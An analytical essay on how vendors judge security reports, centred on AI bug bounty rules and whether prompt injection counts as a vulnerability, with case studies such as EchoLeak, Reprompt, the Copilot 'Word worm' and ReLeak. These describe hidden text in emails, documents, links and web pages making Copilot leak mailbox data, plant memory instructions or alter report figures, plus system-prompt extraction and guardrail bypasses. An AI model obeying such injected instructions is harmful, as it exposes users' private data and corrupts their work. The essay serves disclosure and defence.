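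Cisco tried to stop publication altogether. In July 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to show the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers. Many engineers had assumed that such flaws could only crash a router. That April, Cisco had fixed the flaw he planned to use. ISS agreed to withdraw the talk, and workers tore the slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway on July 27.

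Cisco and ISS sued, and the next day Lynn accepted an injunction against presenting the material again. But copies of the slides were already circulating online, and the lawsuit brought the talk far more attention than it would otherwise have had. Cisco maintained that Lynn had revealed no new vulnerability, only a way to do more with known ones. On July 29, however, it published an advisory acknowledging that the flaw might let an attacker run code.

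Cisco did have a legitimate concern, because many customers had not yet installed the April fix and a public demonstration could help attackers. Vendors still raise this concern. CPO Magazine reported that in 2026 Microsoft called a researcher's release of unpatched Windows flaws "criminal", and that attackers began using some of the flaws almost immediately.

### When attacks and customers are not enough

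Vendors do not always respond quickly, even when a flaw is widely exploited. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Won't Fix This Bad Zero Day (Despite Wide Abuse)* (March 2025) described a weakness that let Windows shortcut files hide malicious commands. At least 11 hacking groups had used it, some for years, yet Microsoft declined to issue a security update. In November 2025, a Windows update began showing the whole command in the shortcut's properties window, so users who checked there could at least see it.

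Pressure from customers is harder to find in these disputes, and customers do not always push for a fix. With AutoRun, Microsoft's partners worried about losing the feature, and some customers wanted it back after the update, so Microsoft gave them a tool to restore it. In a statement to the news organization ProPublica, Microsoft listed "potential customer disruption" first among the factors it considers when setting priorities, ahead of how easily attackers can exploit a flaw. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told The Record that Microsoft faced too little competition for the market to force better security. Steven Weber of UC Berkeley thought buyers, especially governments, could force improvements through their purchasing rules.

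### Microsoft's list of boundaries

Microsoft relied on the idea of a security boundary when it rejected the DogWalk report. The company had published its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* in September 2018, partly so that researchers could predict such decisions. The current version, revised in May 2026, names ten boundaries that Microsoft intends to defend with security updates. One separates each virtual machine from the others on the same computer. Another should stop an unauthorized device on the network from accessing or altering the code and data on a customer's machine. Microsoft also promises to fix, by default, serious flaws in certain security features, such as BitLocker, which encrypts a disk so that a thief cannot read it.

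Microsoft calls other protections "defense in depth". They make attacks harder but have known limits, and Microsoft does not normally issue a security update when someone gets around them. It reasons that a bypass is not a direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or a way to trick the user. This category includes the "Mark of the Web", a tag that Windows puts on downloaded files so that programs can warn people before opening them. The diagnostic tool ignored that tag in DogWalk.

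User Account Control is also in this category, even though its consent window looks like a boundary. When an administrator approves a program, it runs with higher privileges but under the same account as the administrator's ordinary programs. Because all these programs share files and settings, malware without those privileges may be able to alter something the approved program later uses. Microsoft could separate them completely, but many older applications would stop working. Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features* quoted a Vista-era explanation that cited this problem and the enormous cost of building a true boundary. The consent window is still useful, but Microsoft does not guarantee that it will stop malware.

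The case for publishing such a list is strong. Researchers can check it before spending weeks on a bypass that Microsoft will not fix, and they can hold Microsoft to what it has promised. Triagers are more likely to agree with each other. Customers can plan around the list too. For example, Microsoft warns that Windows Server Containers, which share one copy of the system's core, are not meant to separate customers who may attack each other, and it recommends a more isolated type of container for that.

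The usual objection to such a policy is that the vendor controls it. Microsoft reserves the right to "address, or not address" any report based on its own assessment of risk. People can also disagree about whether a flaw crosses one of the listed boundaries. In DogWalk, a remote server placed a program on the victim's computer, which arguably violated the network boundary, but Microsoft emphasized that the user had opened the file. The list made the refusal easier to predict, but Microsoft later decided that the refusal had been wrong.

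### Chrome and the attacker already inside

Some "by design" rulings have held up well. Google's Chrome team has long said in its public security FAQ that the browser's threat model excludes attackers who can log in to a computer as its user or run programs with that user's privileges. Researchers regularly report that such an attacker can read Chrome's saved data or make the browser load malicious code, and the team normally closes these reports.

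Most security experts accept this position because Chrome has no reliable way to defend itself. An attacker with the user's privileges can read the user's files, record what the user types, or replace Chrome with an altered copy. If Chrome blocked one of these methods, the attacker could use another. The supposed flaw also adds little for an attacker who already controls the account. Microsoft applies similar reasoning to Windows. It does not treat the separation between administrators and the kernel, the core of the system, as a security boundary, because administrators can turn off the protections that guard the kernel.

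In 2013, the developer Elliott Kember criticized this position, objecting that anyone who sat down at an unlocked computer could display Chrome's saved passwords. Justin Schuh, who led Chrome's security team, replied that asking for another password would give users a false sense of security. Schuh's technical point was sound, but a simple prompt can stop a nosy colleague who lacks a skilled attacker's abilities. Chrome later began asking for the computer's password. In 2024, Google also made it harder for other programs on Windows to steal the cookies that keep users logged in to websites. Neither change committed Google to defending Chrome against someone who already controls the user's account.

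An AI vendor could make the same argument about an attacker who already controls the user's computer. That argument does not work for the inbox example, because the stranger who sends the email has no access to the user's files until the assistant forwards the contract.

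## What do AI vendors' written rules accept and reject?

Researchers can use Microsoft's list of Windows security boundaries to predict which reports the company will act on. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is usually the vendor's bug bounty rules. They mainly determine who gets paid, but they are often the fullest public account of what the vendor considers intended behavior.

The large AI vendors' rules have a lot in common. A researcher will usually get nothing for showing only that a stranger's text changed a model's answer, but has a much better chance if the text made an agent send a user's private data to the stranger. The rules differ more on cases in which the user approved the action or loosened a setting.

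### GitHub's rules, applied to four reports

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has the most detailed rules. They cover Copilot, its AI coding assistant, which can suggest changes or carry out a task as an agent. The agent works in an environment confined to one repository, which holds a project's files and their history. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review.

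GitHub acknowledges that hostile text in a repository may influence Copilot's output, but it does not pay for reports that show only this. A report may qualify if it shows a "concrete security impact". GitHub's examples are gaining privileges or bypassing an authorization rule, exposing data from another customer or repository, and taking an unauthorized action without a required confirmation. Four invented reports show how the rules work.

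If hidden text in a comment made Copilot tell a developer that an unsafe code library is safe, GitHub would reject a report of the problem because only Copilot's answer changed. GitHub invites researchers to email it about insecure code suggestions, but its bounty program doesn't cover them.

Suppose the hidden text makes Copilot propose a change to a build script, a file of commands that assembles a program. The developer accepts the change and runs the script, which sends the developer's passwords to the attacker. GitHub would reject a report of this attack too, because "the outcome follows from your decision". The report would be eligible if Copilot had applied the change without the confirmation normally required.

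In another case, a developer assigns the agent to a task in one repository, and text in the task description gets it to copy a password from a different private repository. A vulnerability report about this should qualify because the agent went outside its assigned repository. If the password had been in the assigned repository, the report would probably not qualify, since GitHub regards reading that repository as intended behavior.

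The hardest case involves GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The server lets a developer's model work with repositories. Suppose a stranger's comment in a public repository leads the model to fetch a file from the developer's private repository and post it publicly. GitHub gives data moving between repositories as an example of a security impact, but for the MCP server it requires proof that the server returned data, or took an action, that the user's credentials should not allow. Here the developer's credentials allow access to the private file, so, as in the inbox example, every permission check works even though the stranger gets the file. GitHub would therefore probably close the report.

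GitHub's page is more useful than most because it often includes both the reason for a rejection and the evidence that would change the decision. For example, a researcher whose attack depends on an approved change knows to look for a way around the approval.

### When a prompt injection counts

Google launched a bounty program for its AI products in October 2025, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The highest rewards are for "rogue actions", in which an attacker changes a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for these in flagship products such as Gemini and up to $15,000 in a second tier that includes the coding agent Jules. It pays up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data in both tiers. Bonuses can raise a single reward to $30,000, as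 Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported.

News outlets disagreed about whether the program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that it was out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed it among the flaws that qualify. Google seems to exclude direct injections, in which people manipulate a model in their own session, but to accept injections that harm someone else, which helps explain the disagreement. In one of Google's examples, described in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In another, an injection summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

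That distinction goes back to 2023, when Google published its first criteria for AI reports. The criteria covered injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets, but excluded using a product to generate false or prohibited content in one's own session. Variant (a) of the inbox example, in which the assistant forwards a contract without asking, closely resembles Google's email example and would probably qualify.

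Microsoft also judges injections by their results. In August 2023, it extended its bug bar to AI systems to give its engineers and outside researchers a common way to discuss impact (Microsoft, 2023). An injection is "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. It is "Important" if the victim has to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the problem as a "content-related issue" and assesses it under its responsible AI principles.

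Variant (a) looks critical under this classification, although Microsoft does not say whether asking for a summary counts as interaction. The ratings cover only severity, so a researcher cannot infer the bounty from a critical rating.

OpenAI divides agent reports between two programs. Its security bounty covers flaws that give people access beyond their permissions. Its safety bounty covers agent hijackings that work at least half the time. It also covers harmful agent actions that OpenAI has not listed, if the report shows "plausible and material harm". Staff from both programs review safety submissions and may transfer them to the other program. According to SecurityWeek, the safety bounty pays its maximum of $7,500 for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it.

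OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has a written security policy. Its maintainers reject reports of "prompt-injection-only attacks", meaning those that do not also bypass a boundary such as authentication or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code). This is roughly the same test that GitHub applies, but OpenClaw has no money for bounties, so it doesn't save on rewards by rejecting reports.

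The bounty program 0DIN accepts reports about AI products that other organizations make. According to its *Program Scope*, 0DIN judges injections in applications mainly by whether they lead to unauthorized reading, writing or execution. It pays $1,000 to $5,000 for a flaw that exposes data. 0DIN has no obvious reason to protect those products from criticism, so its use of a test similar to the vendors' suggests that judging injections by their results is more than a way for vendors to avoid paying.

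### Problems the vendors send elsewhere

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules, for example by producing instructions it should refuse to give. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from the programs that cover agent flaws, but they still want to hear about some jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers, including biological ones, and Anthropic takes reports by email.

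Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that Google uses a separate channel because feedback submitted inside a product includes the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need both to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model, and a bounty report may lack them. Retraining also fits poorly into a bounty process, where one report normally leads to one repair.

The vendors treat confidential instructions less consistently. Microsoft considers extracting the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model, out of scope. Google's 2023 criteria covered it only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. OpenAI's safety bounty includes outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. An attacker who learns an agent's instructions may be able to hijack the agent more easily, but Microsoft and Google judge the disclosure by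 the information it directly exposes.

Separating content from security is harder when the model can act. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". It does not mention prompt injection. If an Anthropic agent forwarded the inbox user's contract, a model response would have led to a stolen file. A researcher's report would have a better chance of being accepted if it focused on the file and on any permission check that failed to protect it.

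### Approvals, settings and trusted plugins

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, might treat variant (b), in which the user clicks "allow", differently. GitHub rejects reports about changes that a user reviewed and accepted. Microsoft's classification lowers a flaw's severity from "Critical" to "Important" if exploiting it requires a click. Microsoft may have meant a click on a link rather than approval of the harmful action, so the rules do not necessarily conflict. But GitHub sends reports about Copilot's chat extension for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, so two similar Copilot flaws could fall under different standards.

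Anthropic's policy addresses a case similar to (c), in which the user turned confirmations off. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that accepts file edits automatically. In that mode the agent can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may then run a changed file. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and holds the user who enabled the mode responsible.

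Claude Code's documentation supports part of that ruling. Anthropic describes the limit on writing outside the project as "a clear security boundary", and an edit within the project does not cross it. But Anthropic also says there that the mode approves edits and a fixed set of file commands, while other commands still require permission. A researcher could argue that a user who read this would not expect an edited file to become another way to run commands. Anthropic could reply that its agent cannot reliably tell which files other programs will execute.

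Anthropic treats some ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as vulnerabilities. In its May policy, the company said it was working on a broad fix for prompt bypasses that let commands run. It still welcomed reports, but warned that it would probably close as duplicates any that the fix would cover. A "duplicate" label from this period therefore did not necessarily mean another researcher had reported the same bypass first.

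Anthropic also offers $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to document a security risk. A researcher could therefore be paid even if the company kept the behavior and only warned users about it.

OpenClaw places more responsibility on whoever installs it. Its maintainers regard reading files and running commands as "expected" behavior for a plugin that the user has chosen to trust. Its policy also treats it as expected if one operator can see another's data on a shared gateway, the program through which OpenClaw handles messages and tools. The policy recommends separate gateways, computers or operating-system accounts for people who do not trust each other.

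This design is defensible for a personal assistant, which may need only one trusted operator. It is riskier in an office, where an administrator might assume that separate conversations mean separate access. The maintainers also exclude uses that their documentation advises against, so they may reject a report because of a warning the administrator never read.

The main rules compare as follows:

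| Program | When a prompt injection qualifies | What the vendor excludes | What remains open to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | It exposes another repository's or customer's data, or bypasses authorization or a required confirmation | Influence on output alone; changes the user approved | What counts as a "concrete security impact" |
| Google AI products | It alters a victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive data without approval | Jailbreaks, direct injections and alignment issues | What counts as a "clear security impact" |
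| Microsoft AI severity ratings | It takes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user | Influence on output, which Microsoft assesses separately; system prompt extraction | How to classify flaws that are not listed |
| OpenAI safety bounty | It hijacks a victim's agent in at least half of attempts and causes harm or a leak | Jailbreaks | What counts as "plausible and material harm" from other agent actions |
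| Anthropic bounty | No specific rule; the program covers flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations; the effects of automatically accepted edits | Whether a vulnerability exists at all |
| OpenClaw security policy | It also bypasses a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary | Injection alone; ordinary behavior of trusted plugins | Whether the impact involves a documented boundary |

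### How typical these rules are

Most AI vendors' policies are much less detailed. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They searched bounty platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites for ways to report vulnerabilities, and found policies for 168 vendors. The other 96 had no public reporting channel. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

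The researchers divided what those 48 vendors wrote about AI into 422 short passages and assigned each to a set of themes. To check for consistency, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher then coded the rest.

The policies listed types of AI vulnerability as in or out of scope 140 times. Of these mentions, 94 were in scope and 46 were out. The most relevant types for agents, along with the types that vendors most often excluded, were:

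| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization or authentication failure | 10 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept system-level problems, defined by a violated security goal, such as unauthorized access to data. These were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). Model-level problems, defined by a way of attacking or manipulating a model, such as prompt injection, were in scope in 40 of 58 mentions (69%). Problems with a model's features, such as harmful output, were in scope in 25 of 50 mentions (50%). Jailbreaks account for much of the gap between the first two groups. Without them, 79% of model-level mentions were in scope.

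These figures suggest that a researcher should describe an agent flaw by its result. But the study examined written policies, not decisions on reports, so it doesn't show that such a description makes a vendor more likely to accept a report. The counts are also small, with only 14 mentions of prompt injection.

Eight of the vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI problems, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two cited the difficulty of a direct fix. Only the expected-behavior reason amounts to calling the result intended.

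Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 "proactive" because they explained how to report AI problems, though eight of these only offered a separate channel without rewards. Another 115 were "silent", meaning they had a way to report vulnerabilities but no specific rules for AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive".

Only seven of the vendors labeled "restrictive" explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, and some may be young companies that have not yet set up a security process. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor had no AI rules in its policy, but its developers had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

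The study also compared rewards at 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same pay scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional ones.

Policies were changing quickly when the study's data collection ended in August 2025. At least 20 vendors had updated their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 had already done so in 2025. The study predates Google's dedicated AI program and OpenAI's safety bounty. It listed OpenAI among the vendors that accepted AI reports without paying for them, and quoted an OpenAI policy that called model problems unsuitable for bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Seven months after data collection ended, OpenAI was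 offering to pay for reports of reliable agent hijackings.

### How much the vendor still decides

When vendors judge reports by their results, they also decide which results matter. GitHub requires a "concrete" impact, Google requires a "clear" one, and OpenAI requires harm that is "plausible and material". Reasonable people could disagree about whether these words cover a leaked list of file names, or a calendar entry that an attacker added but nobody acted on. Anthropic goes further and reserves "sole discretion" to decide whether a vulnerability exists.

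A vendor can also change which reports qualify by changing its product. A report can qualify under GitHub's rules by showing, among other things, that an agent acted without a "required" confirmation. If that wording applied to the inbox assistant and its vendor had never required confirmation before sending a file, variant (a) would not qualify on this ground. The researcher would have to argue instead that the email got around an authorization rule or exposed one customer's data to another. A vendor should not be able to make a leak acceptable by removing a confirmation step. Google's wording is better for researchers here because it covers leaks of sensitive information "without user approval", whether or not the product was supposed to ask.

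Vendors have good reasons to keep some discretion. They cannot list every harmful thing an agent might do, and a rigid list would exclude new attacks as well as trivial ones. Discretion can also favor researchers. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allowed the reward panel to pay more for unusually clever or severe findings. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

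The volume of poor reports is another reason to require a demonstrated impact, since the requirement lets a triager dismiss many worthless reports without a long investigation. On October 1, 2026, Google suspended most of its bounty program for open-source software until 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google blamed a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Flaws closely linked to its AI products go to its separate AI program.

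That justifies asking for evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving researchers unsure what evidence would be enough. A vendor can be fairly specific without promising to pay for everything. GitHub, for example, tells researchers to show the agent reaching a resource outside its assigned repository, which gives them a definite goal and gives triagers something to check.

Researchers also need to know which rules apply. A shorter version of OpenClaw's security policy excludes all "prompt injection attacks", while a fuller version excludes them only if they do not bypass a boundary. OpenClaw's security program page says that "Nothing is out of scope". If a researcher reported an injection that escapes the sandbox, they could cite the fuller policy and the program page in support, but a maintainer could cite the shorter policy against the report. Anthropic avoids uncertainty about which version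 of its policy applies by promising to judge each vulnerability under the one in force when the researcher disclosed it.

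## Is prompt injection a vulnerability in itself?

Under their rules, the large vendors mostly judge a prompt injection by its results, and some researchers agree. Others think a product has a weakness if a stranger's text can redirect its model, whatever happens next. The disagreement affects what researchers put in their reports, which reports vendors treat as duplicates, and what vendors fix.

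### The injection and what it makes possible

Joseph Thacker, who reports AI flaws to bug bounty programs, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025) that prompt injection is usually a "delivery mechanism". Thacker estimates that around 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after the injection.

Thacker's examples involve an assistant that reads email, like the one in the inbox example. An attacker who hijacked it could steal the user's data by having it display an image from the attacker's website, send an email or open a web page. The hostile text would be nearly the same each time, but each route needs its own fix. The developer could block images from unknown websites, require approval before the assistant sends mail, and let it open only web addresses the user has supplied. These fixes work even if the model never detects the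 hostile text.

Some bounty programs close reports of different attack routes as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. The second researcher then loses the reward, and the developer may leave the second route open. Thacker advises researchers to name the result in the report's title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

In the remaining 5% of cases, Thacker would call the injection itself a vulnerability. For example, a company might use a model to review security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker might write text into the logs that makes the model ignore a real break-in. The harm is the model's wrong answer, so the developer has no image or email to block. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the model. The 95% figure is an impression from experience. Cases like this will presumably become more common as companies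 let models make more decisions without review.

A developer of the AI testing tool Promptfoo, who blogs as mldangelo, applies a stricter test. In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners described four issues in the train operator Eurostar's public chatbot. For example, a user could get around the chatbot's guardrails by editing earlier messages, and could extract its system prompt. The developer replied that most of this was not a vulnerability, because the firm had neither crossed a security boundary nor demonstrated harm. The chatbot had no tools or privileged access, so manipulating it only produced different text. Reading another customer's chats or issuing a refund would have met the developer's test.

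This test spares security teams from reports about imaginary harm, but it can delay a fix until the product becomes more dangerous. A company may later connect the chatbot to its booking system without retesting the guardrails. Pen Test Partners was partly concerned about such future features.

### Why some experts call it unfixable

Vendors ask researchers to report each prompt injection privately, like any other flaw. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury (2025) argues that this misleads users by creating "an illusion of security", because a vendor that blocks one prompt can call the flaw fixed even though another prompt will work, often on the same day.

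Bargury compares injections to malware. When researchers find new malware, they publish its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that everyone can watch for it, rather than privately reporting every new piece to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows. In Bargury's view, a successful injection shows how a vendor has chosen to trade safety for power, and customers need to see this to make informed choices. Private disclosure is still appropriate for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which the vendor can correct.

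The AutoRun dispute supports part of this comparison. Assigning a separate CVE to every worm that spread through AutoRun would have achieved little, but turning the feature off for USB drives probably prevented many infections. The comparison is a weaker argument for publishing prompts, because publishing a prompt releases the attack itself, whereas publishing a hash identifies malware without helping anyone run it.

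David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, but still calls it a "class of vulnerability". He warns that companies are adding AI to most applications, and that if they don't design for prompt injection, a wave of breaches may follow like the one SQL injection caused. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected against the attack. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

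David C wants whoever is responsible for a system to know that some risk will remain, and wants developers to use ordinary code, which behaves the same way every time, to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. Bargury and David C disagree about whether to call prompt injection a "vulnerability", but both want the people who rely on agents to know about the danger.

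### How Microsoft ruled on Copilot

Microsoft's rulings on its Copilot assistants are a useful test case because the company has published criteria and has both accepted and rejected reports. It lists prompt injection as a type of vulnerability but defines it as injected instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", so an injection without such an impact doesn't meet the definition.

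In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell said publicly that Microsoft had closed four of his reports on Copilot. According to the technology company TecnetOne, Russell used direct and indirect injections to reveal the system prompt. He also got Copilot to accept a forbidden type of file by encoding it as text, and ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft replied that the behavior crossed no security boundary, gave no unauthorized access to data and affected only the user's own session. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as saying the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

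Microsoft accepted a report about EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs sent an employee an email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. It put confidential information in the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent it to the attacker when trying to load the image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

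EchoLeak got past a filter for hostile text, a filter for outside links and a browser rule about where images could come from. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Ravia wrote that it could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes a leak of "limited data to which the victim already has access". The victim's access to the data was no reason to reject the report, because the attacker wasn't authorized to see it.

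In *Reprompt*, the security company Varonis describes an attack it found on the personal version of Copilot. When the victim clicked a link to the real Copilot website, Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as if the victim had typed it. A safeguard against leaks checked only the first request, according to Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026), so the attacker could send more. The exposed data included the victim's conversation history and recently used files. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by January 13, 2026, according to Windows Central.

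Reprompt also shows why Thacker wants reports to be specific. Copilot did not need to run a prompt from a link without the user's confirmation, so Microsoft could fix the flaw without teaching the model to tell instructions from data.

The researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaws behind CVE-2026-24299, as described in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot find an email in the victim's mailbox and send its contents to Rehberger's server through a preview feature. In another, a document planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory that made it leak passwords in later conversations. Rehberger first reported the preview leak on October 16, 2025. Microsoft awarded a bounty in December and resolved the case on March 5, 2026.

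Microsoft's criteria predict most of these outcomes:

| Report | Could an attacker get someone else's private data? | What the criteria predict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: system prompt | No | Not a vulnerability, because the criteria exclude it by name | Closed |
| Russell: forbidden file type | No | No specific rule, so Microsoft has discretion | Closed |
| Russell: commands in the isolated environment | No | No specific rule, so Microsoft has discretion | Closed |
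| EchoLeak | Yes, without a click | Critical | Fixed |
| Reprompt | Yes, after one click | Important | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Yes, during ordinary use of Copilot | Critical or Important, depending on what counts as user interaction | Rated Critical and fixed |

The last row may help explain how Microsoft would rate variant (a) of the inbox example, in which the user only asks for a summary. Microsoft apparently didn't count typing a greeting as user interaction; counting it would have lowered the rating. But the CVSS rating in STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists user interaction as required, and the same flaw gets a score of only 5.3 out of 10. A security team that sorts flaws by CVSS score could therefore give low priority to one that Microsoft considers critical.

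Russell's strongest reply to Microsoft was that Anthropic's Claude refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. This is a good answer to the argument that all language models have the same limitation. It is less effective against Microsoft's stated reason, that the behavior affected nobody else, because a behavior can be fixable without being a vulnerability. Claude's refusals also don't prove that it would resist the same attacks in different words.

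The report about running commands was probably Russell's most promising, but such an environment exists so that Copilot can run code safely. Microsoft did patch a more serious problem there. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) describes how the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run commands with system-level access. Russell's report, as TecnetOne describes it, included no such gain in privileges.

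### Changed figures, no stolen data

Microsoft's criteria are harder to apply when an attack changes information instead of stealing it. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the finished file. The hidden text could then affect the next person who used that file with Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two Microsoft fixes had not corrected the underlying flaw.

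Under Microsoft's criteria, this attack would probably count as a content issue, because no private data reaches the attacker and Copilot edits a document that the user asked it to work on. That seems a poor description of an attack that can halve the numbers in a company's financial report and spread to other people's files. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability fits better because it includes harm to integrity. Microsoft evidently considered the problem worth fixing, however it classified it.

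Microsoft's own researchers also treat some influence on output as an attack. They found real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants through links with prewritten prompts, and called an assistant that gave biased advice "compromised". In August 2026, Microsoft patched CoSnitch, another flaw that Varonis had found. According to UNU, hidden text on a web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory. These instructions could influence later answers or make real security warnings seem harmless.

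Måløy's attack resembles Thacker's exception because the user relies on the output itself. Word removes color and font size before passing text to Copilot, so the model can read white text that a person cannot see. Microsoft could remove the hidden text first, which would make the attack easier to notice, but an attacker could still put the instruction in ordinary type on page 60 of a long document.

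### Does "it can't be fixed" settle anything?

Some commentators on Russell's reports argued that prompt injection is a known limitation of language models and therefore not a vulnerability. Microsoft gave different reasons, but other vendors could use this argument to close almost any report about an agent. The argument fails under the definitions of a vulnerability used by CERT/CC and the CVE Program, neither of which requires that a fix exist.

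The argument is much better as a reason not to pay for every successful prompt. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter. Once a vendor knows that a certain kind of email can hijack its agent, it is unlikely to learn much from another wording. Paying for each one would encourage researchers to produce variations, and assigning each a CVE would give security teams more identifiers to track but nothing to install. Microsoft's Copilot bounty generally excludes categories of flaws for which the company is already investigating a broad fix.

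But two injections are variants in this sense only if they use the same route and have the same result. Researchers have repeatedly found new routes for getting data out of Copilot. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, combined an injection with two conventional web flaws to steal emails and files after one click. In January, Varonis had said that Reprompt did not affect the workplace version of Copilot. Varonis later wrote, in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that it was surprised to find part of the technique working there too.

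On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an unopened email. Microsoft had patched these "ReLeak" flaws between September 17 and November 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The attacks sent the data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' complaint that "too little progress has been made".

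If Microsoft had dismissed these reports as more prompt injection, it would have left open specific routes it could close. Still, the repeated discoveries partly support Bargury's warning about false comfort. Each repair was real, but a customer who read that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak could easily have overestimated Copilot's safety. Rehberger found that the browser rules meant to stop leaks differed between versions of Copilot and often allowed too many websites.

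The lack of a complete fix is a poor reason to leave users uninformed. If no update can remove the danger, users can protect themselves only by changing how they use the product, which requires knowing about the problem.

Microsoft gives organizations the general warning to trust AI only with "information you could afford to expose". Taken literally, this would stop most companies from connecting Copilot to their email, which is one of its main uses. Microsoft could more usefully tell administrators which features can send data out and how to restrict them. Customers also need to be able to see when something has gone wrong. Rehberger noted that Microsoft turned on Copilot's long-term memory by default in workplaces, although, according to its documentation in April 2026, changes to that memory left no entries in the audit log.

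The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection does not justify leaving an agent's powers unchanged. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. If a developer removes any one of these, an attacker can't use an injection to steal the data, even if the model follows the hostile instructions. Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by default because it reads email and shared documents, so Rehberger considers the third the only one Microsoft can realistically control.

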